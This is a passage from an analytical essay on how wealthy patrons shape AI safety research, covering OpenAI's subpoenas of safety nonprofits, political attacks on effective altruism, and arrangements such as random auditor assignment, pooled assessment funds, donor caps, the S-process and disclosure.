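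Adding patrons helps only if they form their own opinions. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism’s New Kingmakers* predicts that the newly rich staff of AI companies will turn to a small group of advisers, including Coefficient and Longview. If all five funders in the example follow one adviser, the good idea's chance of being funded falls back to 30 per cent.

Reich's defence also depends on someone outside the experiment judging whether it has worked. In AI policy, Coefficient has paid for some of the people who might make that judgement. POLITICO's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* found Open Philanthropy-funded AI and biosecurity staff in congressional offices, including those of the three senators Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, had asked to help investigate AI. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told POLITICO that this network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety.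 These critics had a rival view to promote, and Congress badly lacked technical expertise. But a senator who asks one of the funded staff whether Coefficient's favourite research has succeeded does not get the independent judgement that Reich's defence requires.

The defence therefore worked better for Open Philanthropy in 2016 than it does for Coefficient now. When Karnofsky made AI a priority, he was adding a neglected question to a debate that companies and universities dominated, and others could easily ignore his answer. A decade later, Coefficient can decide whether an entire line of safety research continues. Large companies and governments still provide some competition, so the defence partly holds, but it now depends on Coefficient's support for people who disagree with it and on other funders' willingness to act without its advice.

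### Subpoenas and political attacks

Opponents of AI safety groups have increasingly used questions about funding to attack them. In August 2025 Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the watchdog the Midas Project, received two 15-page subpoenas from OpenAI, one for himself and one for his organisation. Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that the company wanted to know the source, date and amount of all the group's funding. OpenAI also demanded documents about its plans to restructure, which the group had criticised. At least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas.

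OpenAI, defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, said it wanted to know whether he was behind its critics. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas could reveal conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The suspicion had some basis for one recipient, the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had given $10 million ten years earlier. It was far-fetched for the Midas Project, which had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year. According to Futurism, Kwon thought the timing of the group's creation raised "transparency questions", and Johnston replied that it had never taken money from Musk.

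OpenAI's demands went well beyond Musk. Encode, a three-person group, had worked on California's AI safety law SB 53, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer there, said OpenAI had asked for his private communications about the law. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin conceded that OpenAI might have been acting in good faith if it had asked only about funders and contact with Musk. The judge in the case also became uneasy about how much the company was asking for. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly, "this doesn't seem great."

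Johnston avoided handing over most of the documents, but insurers then refused to cover his organisation, at least one of them because of the dispute. Small groups can suffer this kind of damage whatever is in their accounts. American courts have recognised the danger since at least 1958, when the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its list of members, because exposure could frighten people away. Telling readers who paid for a report is different from giving a powerful opponent a list of people to pressure.

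OpenAI was also an odd judge of other people's independence. It is controlled by a nonprofit that is now a prospective patron of the field, and all but one of the nonprofit's board members also sit on the company's board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

The argument about funders reached national politics in November 2025, when David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces his claim to the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups and calculated that a few donors connected with effective altruism had given more than $1 billion to work on the risk of catastrophe from AI. As evidence that the money had changed opinion, Sacks cited a survey in which 83 per cent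 of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent in the United States.

Weiss-Blatt was right that a few donors supply much of the money, but the survey gives little support to Sacks's argument. It found almost the same figure in Canada (40 per cent) and a lower one in the Netherlands (36 per cent), where these donors have spent far less. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about.

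The attacks grew in September 2026, after several AI leaders called for slower development. The US defence department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo accused effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of preferring "shrimp over families". *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes a wider effort by the administration to cast them as the enemy.

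Conservative publications have looked at who funds independent research organisations. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) argues that allies of Anthropic backed organisations that presented themselves as independent, and *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) makes a related criticism from the left, arguing that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth.

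These attacks are partly based on fact. Berger told Smith that Coefficient does "fund a lot of the EA infrastructure", and readers are entitled to know that several groups with different names share a patron. But Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The campaign had not visibly succeeded by then, as a Politico poll found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

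### Why a funder's identity does not refute a finding

Adelstein's short answer to Sacks was that some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Whether a claim about AI is true depends on what AI systems do. If METR publishes a test that a sceptic can repeat, Jaan Tallinn's shares don't affect the result.

Funding matters more when a reader has to take someone's word. Suppose a reader thinks it as likely as not that a model is dangerous. A careful evaluator would report danger in 80 per cent of cases where it was real and 20 per cent where it was not. An evaluator whose patron fears AI raises the alarm too easily, in 96 per cent and 64 per cent of cases. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two percentages:

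| Evaluator | Odds of danger after an alarming report | Probability of danger | Probability of danger after a reassuring report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 ÷ 20 = 4 to 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Too easily alarmed | 96 ÷ 64 = 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 10% |

An evaluator's bias toward raising the alarm makes an alarming report less informative, but the report should still leave the reader more worried than before. The reader could reasonably dismiss it altogether only if the evaluator were equally likely to raise the alarm whether or not the model was dangerous. The bias also makes a reassuring report more convincing, which is why METR's finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down deserved particular attention.

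Agreement among people with different interests can also support a claim. Curi and Caputo note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had joined the calls to slow AI development. They run or own rival companies, and Altman's company had subpoenaed safety groups a year earlier. They may all be wrong, or each may hope that a slowdown would hurt someone else more, but Moskovitz's grants cannot explain why they agree.

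None of this answers the complaint about the agenda, since a patron's grantees may be right about everything they study. A critic making that complaint has to say what the patron left out and why it mattered more than something the patron chose. Gebru and Torres do this by pointing to data workers and biased software, and anyone can check their claim against the grant lists. The White House memo's remarks about shrimp identify no question about AI that the patrons should have funded.

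## Which arrangements reduce a patron's influence?

Research organisations and funders have many ways to limit a patron's influence, but hardly anyone has tested them by experiment. A patron can influence research by choosing whom to fund and renew, and through researchers' self-censorship, the threat of withdrawal and shared social circles. Most arrangements address only some of these routes, and a few just transfer the patron's influence to someone else. The best experiment, in the Indian state of Gujarat, involved pressure on auditors of factory pollution rather than on researchers.

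### Random assignment in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting factories to submit an audit every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. No audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false readings. Despite these safeguards, factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

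Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial of a different system, which they designed with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories and put a random half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
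- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a factory to be within the legal pollution limit, often just below it. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, polluted less.

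Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more truthfully for factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could top up a higher fee with a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and checks would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find work. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. Some evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that the accuracy bonus helped, but the experiment cannot show whether a central pool would have worked alone.

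The engineers could also measure the same chimney again ten days later, but a funder trying to check a forecast about advanced AI would have nothing similar to measure.

### A common fund for AI assessments

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a central fund for testing AI models. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at mid-2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. It would also move assessors between companies after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

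The plan would stop a company from dismissing an assessor after a harsh report or hinting that a mild one would bring more work. It would also supply the pooled money that Anthropic said it wanted when it hired Accenture directly. But it does not include Gujarat's random assignment or routine repeat measurements, and its rotation rule is similar to the one Gujarat already had when its auditors were filing false readings.

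Whoever runs the pool chooses what it funds. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, could start the fund. If those companies also picked its managers, they would recover much of the influence they had given up. An outside manager, however, may close. The AI Safety Fund, a smaller pool, has more than $10 million from the same four companies and from philanthropists including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran it at first but announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, so the fund needed a new manager.

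A larger fund could pay a second team to rerun a fifth of the tests on the same version of a model. This would work well for a test with a clear score, such as how often a model breaks into a practice network, but less well for METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, because two honest teams could interpret the same internal evidence differently. Random assignment also requires enough qualified assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while the AI Evaluator Forum has 12 members, and a biosecurity group cannot do the work of a team that studies automated research.

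A patron could choose grantees by lottery. Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded one type of grant by drawing lots among the proposals that its reviewers consider eligible. In the Fernández Pinto simulation, a funder that chose at random weakened a company's hold over a field. A lottery prevents a patron from favouring congenial applicants among those who qualify, but also from favouring the best ones, and somebody still has to decide who qualifies.

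### Limiting or refusing a donor's money

An organisation can cap the share of its income that comes from any one donor. If the cap is *c* and other donors give *R*, the most it can accept from its main patron is:

*R* × *c* ÷ (1 − *c*)

A group with $3 million from other donors could accept another $3 million from its patron if it capped the patron's share of its funding at 50 per cent, but only $1 million if it set the cap at 25 per cent. The lower cap makes the patron's departure much easier to survive, but the group has to turn down $2 million it could have spent on research. A cap does not affect how the patron picks grantees.

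US tax law discourages many charities from relying on a single donor. They must show that at least a third of their support over five years comes from the public, and most of a very large gift from one person does not count towards that third. But a gift through a donor-advised fund generally counts in full, because it legally comes from another public charity. A group can therefore pass the test while getting most of its money from one family.

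Other organisations refuse certain donors. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains journalists and publishes Transformer, takes no money from companies that develop frontier AI and does not currently accept personal gifts from their employees. METR has a similar ban. Transformer found that practice varies widely. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, while the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from those companies' staff.

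Refusing a donor's money is the surest protection against that donor's influence, but other donors with the same interest can remain. Tarbell's ban does not cover early investors who never worked at an AI company. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $783,000 for Tarbell from Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round. Refusing some donors can also give the remaining ones more influence. If an organisation with five equal donors gives up two, each remaining donor's share of its income rises from a fifth to a third.

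Nobody has measured whether such bans change what organisations publish. The main argument for them is that they make an organisation appear more independent, which may be reason enough for an evaluator to adopt one.

### Money the patron cannot take back

A long unrestricted grant lets the grantee choose its own topics and removes the threat of withdrawal until the grant nears its end. A patron can reduce that later threat by deciding each year whether to fund the third year ahead, so that a refusal always leaves the grantee two years to find another funder. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute similarly gave scientists it dropped two more years of funding.

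Under this arrangement, the patron can't stop quickly when a project goes wrong. Evidence on the benefits comes mostly from grantees. The Center for Effective Philanthropy followed organisations that had received very large unrestricted gifts from MacKenzie Scott, and reported in *Breaking the Mold* (2025) that most thought the money had strengthened their finances. Recipients who hope for another gift have reason to be positive, although Scott asks for so little reporting that they would have few chances to flatter her.

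Reserves give a grantee time to find other funding if a patron leaves, and an endowment can free it from needing grant renewals. An endowment that pays out 4 per cent a year must hold $250 million to support a $10 million budget. A patron who thinks AI could become dangerous within a few years will probably prefer to spend that money now. An endowment also protects an institute whose work has stopped being useful, because no patron can withdraw the money.

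The founding patron still makes the most important choice, which is what kind of institution to fund. In 1930 Louis Bamberger and his sister Caroline Fuld, who had sold a department store, gave $5 million to create the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They had planned to pay for a medical school until the educator Abraham Flexner talked them out of it. The institute's scholars never had to ask the family to renew their funding, but they had their posts because Flexner had persuaded the two donors.

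### Selling the shares

A patron or foundation with a stake in the industry under study can sell that stake and buy a broad mix of investments. In the earlier example, a research group that relied on a foundation for half its income lost 15 per cent of its total income when one company's shares halved in value. If the foundation had cut its stake in the company from 60 to 10 per cent of its wealth, the group would have lost only 2.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5).

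The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, once owned all of a drug company. It began selling its shares in 1986 and sold the last large block to a rival, Glaxo, in 1995. After that, its budget for medical research no longer depended on one firm's drugs.

A sale removes a financial interest only if the proceeds go elsewhere, and a transfer like Moskovitz and Tuna's passes the interest to the new owner. Selling early can also leave a patron with much less to give away. A patron who had sold Anthropic shares in 2025, for example, would have missed most of the gain. A sale also doesn't change the patron's beliefs or friendships.

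### Who controls publication?

A contract can guarantee researchers the right to publish whatever they find. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, compared a leading thyroid drug with cheaper versions for its manufacturer, under a contract that required the company's written consent to publish. She found that patients could use the drugs interchangeably, and the company's objections delayed publication until 1997, about seven years after she had finished the study. Epoch AI, by contrast, had negotiated terms with OpenAI that let it publish its low score for o3 without asking the company's permission.

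A patron who never meant to interfere loses little by granting researchers the right to publish without approval, so a refusal is evidence that the patron may want to interfere. But the right protects only finished work, so it does not help a researcher who never starts a study or who loses the next grant after publishing one.

Editorial separation goes further by keeping donors out of decisions about individual stories or studies. Tarbell pays the salaries of fellows at established news organisations. It says that neither it nor its donors control what the fellows write, and that it does not select fellows for their ideology. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* is sceptical of the arrangement but notes that NBC told readers about one such link, to the Future of Life Institute.

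Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) bars its funders, the largest of which is Coefficient Giving, from choosing stories or seeing them before publication. It also bars staff from owning shares in companies they cover. The document lists the publication's core views, including that AI may soon change society radically. Coefficient can support those views by funding the publication, without choosing or reviewing its stories.

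Donors can also steer coverage by funding particular subjects. AJI, a journalism institute behind the Washington news site NOTUS, follows a standard from the Institute for Nonprofit News that lets donors support coverage of a particular topic but gives them no right to review it. A newsroom could follow this rule and still have one paid reporter on AI catastrophe and none on AI in hiring.

Publication rights and editorial separation stop a patron from giving orders, so they are least effective against influence that does not require orders.

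### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has several people compete to advise a patron. It calls its method the S-process, short for simulation process, and has used it mainly to distribute Tallinn's money. thezvi, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, writes as someone who has judged applications for the fund and reports that the core of the process has not changed since 2021. It works like this:

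1. An organisation applies, and a "speculator" decides whether to approve a small, quick grant. This is in effect the entrance to the main round, because over 95 per cent of the applications considered in past rounds had received one. Tallinn or an adviser to the fund picks the speculators, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
2. Tallinn chooses the recommenders who will judge the applications. They declare their conflicts of interest and cannot direct money to a group where they have one.
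3. For each organisation they assess, recommenders estimate how valuable the first dollar would be, how much money the organisation could use before more became worthless, and how the value falls in between.
4. The recommenders read each other's notes, argue and revise their estimates.
5. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the recommenders, setting out how much he values letting each of them direct the next dollar.
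6. Software distributes the budget in small steps. At each step, the recommender whom Tallinn values most at that point gives the money to the organisation where that recommender thinks it will do most good, taking into account what the organisation has already received from everyone.
7. Tallinn adjusts the results and settles the final amounts.

Suppose two recommenders, Ada and Ben, have $600,000 to divide among three groups in steps of $100,000. This table shows how much each of them values a group's first, second and third $100,000. The software never compares Ada's numbers with Ben's, so they can use different scales.

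| Recommender and group | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, laboratory | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Ada, policy group | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Ada, theory group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, laboratory | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben, policy group | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, theory group | 8 | 5 | 2 |

If they take equal turns and Ada goes first, she gives $100,000 to the laboratory and Ben gives $100,000 to the theory group. Each then does the same again. The laboratory's third $100,000 is worth only 3 to Ada, so she uses her last turn on the policy group, while Ben stays with the theory group. Tallinn can change this outcome by giving Ada more of the turns:

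| Turns | Laboratory | Policy group | Theory group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three each | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Four for Ada, two for Ben | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| All six for Ada | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |

When Ada and Ben get equal turns, the theory group receives the most money, even though Ada thinks it is worthless. A group needs only one enthusiastic recommender to get funding, which helps unusual research that a committee might reject. But if Tallinn loses confidence in Ben, he can cut the theory group's funding from $300,000 to nothing, even if neither recommender has changed their opinion.

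In the 2025 round, the fund recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 97 per cent of it came from three recommenders on a "Freedom Track" concerned with concentrations of power. The fund had expected that track to direct $2 million to $4 million in total, but it directed $14 million. A "Fairness Track" with the same expected budget directed $1.8 million. Tallinn's valuations of the recommenders partly determine how the money is split between tracks.

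The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) states that funders may make grants the process did not endorse. In an earlier round, the fund included a grant to MIT that Tallinn, one of its funders, had made unilaterally.

*Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts the S-process with giving money to a foundation and deferring to its staff on the details. In that comparison, the S-process mostly limits the power of advisers. Tallinn hears more opinions than a patron with one set of advisers would, but delegates less.

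The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process weakens the link between one grant and the next. Its panel of recommenders changes from year to year, and the fund generally does not follow what grantees do with the money (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026), so grantees have no long-serving grant officer to please. However, recommenders often come from the same circles as applicants. In the late 2021 round, most of the $9.6 million went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, although the fund has no formal tie to the movement.

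The process is also slow and laborious. *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a recommender in that year's round, reports faulty software, five months between deadline and decision, and far more work than the promised 30 hours. The recommender read no application in full, but thought the grants were moderately good and probably worth more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. The fund replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 applications, and that speculators had approved over $8 million in quick grants in April and May.

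The same critic says the fund has tried to limit how much of the money goes to "advocacy" projects. Another recommender replied that the fund had suggested they not write about their greatest concern until it settled a policy in September, and that they would wait. The suggestion may have been reasonable, but it shows that advisers, like grantees, can hold back criticism.

Oliver Habryka's new platform uses a similar method with several patrons. According to *Lightcone Commons* (2026), evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money they recommend, while funders keep full control and can leave at any time. The fee makes careful work worth an evaluator's time, but evaluators who lose a large patron's trust will also lose income.

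### EA Funds separates from Open Philanthropy

A funder that depends on a larger one can try to become more independent of it. EA Funds runs several grant programmes, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and pandemics, and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement. By 2023 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was providing a substantial part of both funds' budgets and paying all of EA Funds' running costs. Both funds' chairs also worked at Open Philanthropy, and their manager there sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity.

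After FTX collapsed, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy both wanted EA Funds to be visibly independent, partly so that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. The two chairs agreed to step down, and the head of EA Funds began reporting to a different board member. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a six-month offer to add $2 to every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million for each fund. It excluded very large donors from the match so that the funds would not come to depend on another big patron.

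When Open Philanthropy offered to match donations to funds such as the Long-Term Future Fund, other donors decided how much it gave, but it still supplied two-thirds of the matched money. The funds also expected to have less to spend. The Long-Term Future Fund forecast $360,000 a month, including the match, but saw about $1 million a month of projects worth supporting.

By 21 December the Long-Term Future Fund had used its whole match, which implies that small donors had made about $1.75 million in eligible gifts. The fund had expected $720,000 over six months. The EA Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match. Donors were evidently willing to replace some of the patron's money for AI safety, but much less willing to do so for building the movement.

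The new rules were aimed at chairs, and an ordinary fund manager could still also work at Open Philanthropy. Outsiders could test whether the separation had an effect by checking if the funds began to support more projects that Open Philanthropy had turned down.

### Can disclosure backfire?

Disclosure is the cheapest and most common safeguard, and is supposed to let readers discount what they read. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had examined it closely.

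Advisers who earned more for accurate guesses suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about the incentive and about $24 when they did. The guessers discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, further from the average of about $14 in the group whose advisers earned more for accuracy.

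Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest that advisers may have felt entitled to exaggerate once they had given a warning, or may have exaggerated because they expected their advice to be discounted. Students advising strangers about coins have no reputation to protect, so a research institute might behave better. But its readers would find it even harder to correct for bias, since someone who learns that the Future of Life Institute helps to pay a reporter's salary has no obvious way to decide how much of the article to disbelieve.

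Later experiments were more encouraging. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, the requirement to disclose led many to avoid one. Disclosure may therefore work best on organisations that have other sources of funding. METR can turn down an embarrassing donor because others will pay, while a small group with only one willing patron has to take the money and disclose the connection.

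Disclosure covers only the relationships that the rules define as conflicts of interest. Transformer's policy requires disclosure of romantic and financial relationships but exempts friendships, which are common in a field as small as AI safety.

### Comparing the arrangements

Seven of these 13 arrangements do little about a patron's first choice of whom to fund, and only two, random assignment and refusing the money, block it. The first row of the table draws on the Gujarat experiment, treating the factory as the patron. The other rows are judgements based on how each arrangement works and on the cases above. "Open" means the arrangement does little to stop that kind of influence.

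| Arrangement | Choosing whom to fund | Choosing whom to renew | Self-censorship | Threat of withdrawal | Shared circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, fixed pay and repeat checks | Blocked | Blocked | Weakened | Blocked | Weakened |
| Pooled fund with its own managers | Passes to the managers | Passes to the managers | Weakened | Weakened | Open |
| Cap on one donor's share | Open | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Open |
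| Refusing certain donors | Blocked for those donors | Blocked for those donors | Weakened | Blocked for those donors | Open |
| Long unrestricted grant | Open | Delayed | Weakened | Delayed | Open |
| Reserves | Open | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Open |
| Endowment | Open | Blocked | Weakened | Blocked | Open |
| Selling conflicted shares | Financial motive removed | Financial motive removed | Weakened | Financial motive removed | Open |
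| Guaranteed publication rights | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Editorial separation | Open | Open | Weakened | Open | Open |
| S-process | Weakened | Weakened | Open | Open | Weakened |
| Separate staff and boards, as at EA Funds | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Open | Weakened |
| Disclosure | Open | Open | Open | Open | Visible, if the rules cover it |
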